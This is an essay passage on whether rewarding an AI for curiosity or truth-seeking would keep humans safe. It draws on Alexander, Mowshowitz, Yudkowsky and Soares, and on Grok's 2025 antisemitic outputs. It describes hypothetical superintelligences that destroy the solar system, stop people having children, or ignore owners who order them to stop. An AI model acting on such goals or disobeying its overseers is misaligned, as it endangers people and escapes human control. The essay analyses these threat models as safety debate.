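Musk often treats curiosity, truth-seeking and understanding as one goal, but they can lead to very different behaviour. Mowshowitz notes that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere. Alexander describes an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. It might destroy the solar system, since it could then be certain it knew every fact about what was there.

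In both examples, the machine is rewarded for how complete its knowledge is, so it gains by making the world simpler. A machine rewarded for learning has an incentive not to, because simplifying the world would destroy things it could still learn from. But that incentive weakens as it learns more, and once people had nothing left to teach it, this kind of curiosity would not protect them either.

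Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a broader objection in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient means of producing truths. The machine could presumably produce more truths by turning the same resources into computers and scientific instruments. Musk can reply that some truths are about people and that people use very few resources. That reply works only if the machine values those truths highly enough, and the goal of truth-seeking doesn't require it to.

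Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that engineers can give an AI the exact goal they have in mind. Their example is Grok, xAI's language model. In 2025, the company instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk said it had been too eager to please and too easy to manipulate. The incident shows that an instruction can have effects its writers did not want. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if engineers trained a model on a curiosity reward from the start.

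Alexander's version of the point applies more directly to training. Suppose engineers reward an AI whenever it acts curious, and it finds Mayan cities and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. It might have learned to be curious only about things that already exist. It could later stop people from having children, because children would make the world more complicated. Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders, because its owners could order it to be curious and then tell it to stop. A machine that cared only about satisfying its curiosity might not obey them.

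These objections are much weaker if the machine also has other goals, and Musk has been adding some. He told Patel that he would impress on Grok the importance of expanding human consciousness. Huxiu's *马斯克在《编码上帝》访谈中称人类或为超级AI启动程序* (2026) translates into Chinese a podcast released on 1 December 2026, in which he praised an idea he had heard years earlier at a conference in Puerto Rico. The idea was that an AI could aim to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, letting people do what they wanted as long as they did not harm others. He also suggested that people should remain as a safeguard, since nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is.

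Unlike the reward for curiosity, the reward for a goal of this kind need not fade. An engineer could give a person's freedom the same weight in the thousandth year as in the first. The engineer would still have to define freedom and decide whose counts when two people's plans conflict, which again raises the question Musk hoped to avoid, of whose morality to use. If the machine did protect people, it would do so mainly because it was rewarded for their freedom, and its curiosity would contribute little.

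### Is boredom useful to any agent?

So far the machine has been curious because its designers made it so. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that an intelligent machine would not necessarily become curious otherwise. He considers the desire for a steady supply of moderate novelty a human value, which other minds may not share. He was arguing against the view that any intelligent machine would become curious, since an agent that never gets bored with what it is doing will never find anything better.

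He uses "moderate" to mean a middle level of novelty. People get bored with replaying the same level of a video game, but not with breathing, which they cannot avoid repeating, or with thinking, which covers an immense range of possibilities. Between those two extremes, they want roughly something with a learnable element that their earlier insights do not cover. Some of his readers replied that plenty of people happily play the same game thousands of times, although each round may contain small novelties that an onlooker would miss.

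Yudkowsky accepts that evolution probably gave us boredom because it made our ancestors explore, but he argues that we now value novelty for its own sake and that boredom is only one way of exploring. His example of an agent that explores without boredom is a machine that wants only paperclips. It would put some resources into looking for better methods while using the best one it had found so far. As the search brought smaller and smaller improvements, it would search less and make more paperclips, in the same way each time.

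Suppose the machine makes one paperclip per step and has 10,000 steps left. If it uses a step for research, it makes one fewer paperclip, but finding a method that raises output by a tenth would add about 1,000 paperclips over the remaining time. Research is therefore worthwhile as long as each step has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. With a million steps left, the machine would keep searching until the chance fell below 1 in 100,000.

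The objection to Yudkowsky is right about a largely unexplored world. A machine with billions of years ahead of it would have reason to keep exploring for a very long time, even if the odds of success were tiny. But it would explore only what might help it make paperclips. It would study people to learn whether they could help or get in its way, and once it knew, it would have no reason to keep studying them.

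Agents with fading rewards are closer to us in this respect, because novelty or learning is part of their objective and they need no other reason to pursue it. But they may differ from us in what they count as new. A person would see a game level with slightly different colours as the same level, but a count-based bonus computed from raw images might treat it as a new one. Yudkowsky also imagines aliens who get bored more easily than we do and might look at one day in one person's life and ignore the rest of us. A machine that treated so many different things as the same could lose interest in people long before it understood them, while one that treated every small difference as new might watch the same street corner for centuries.
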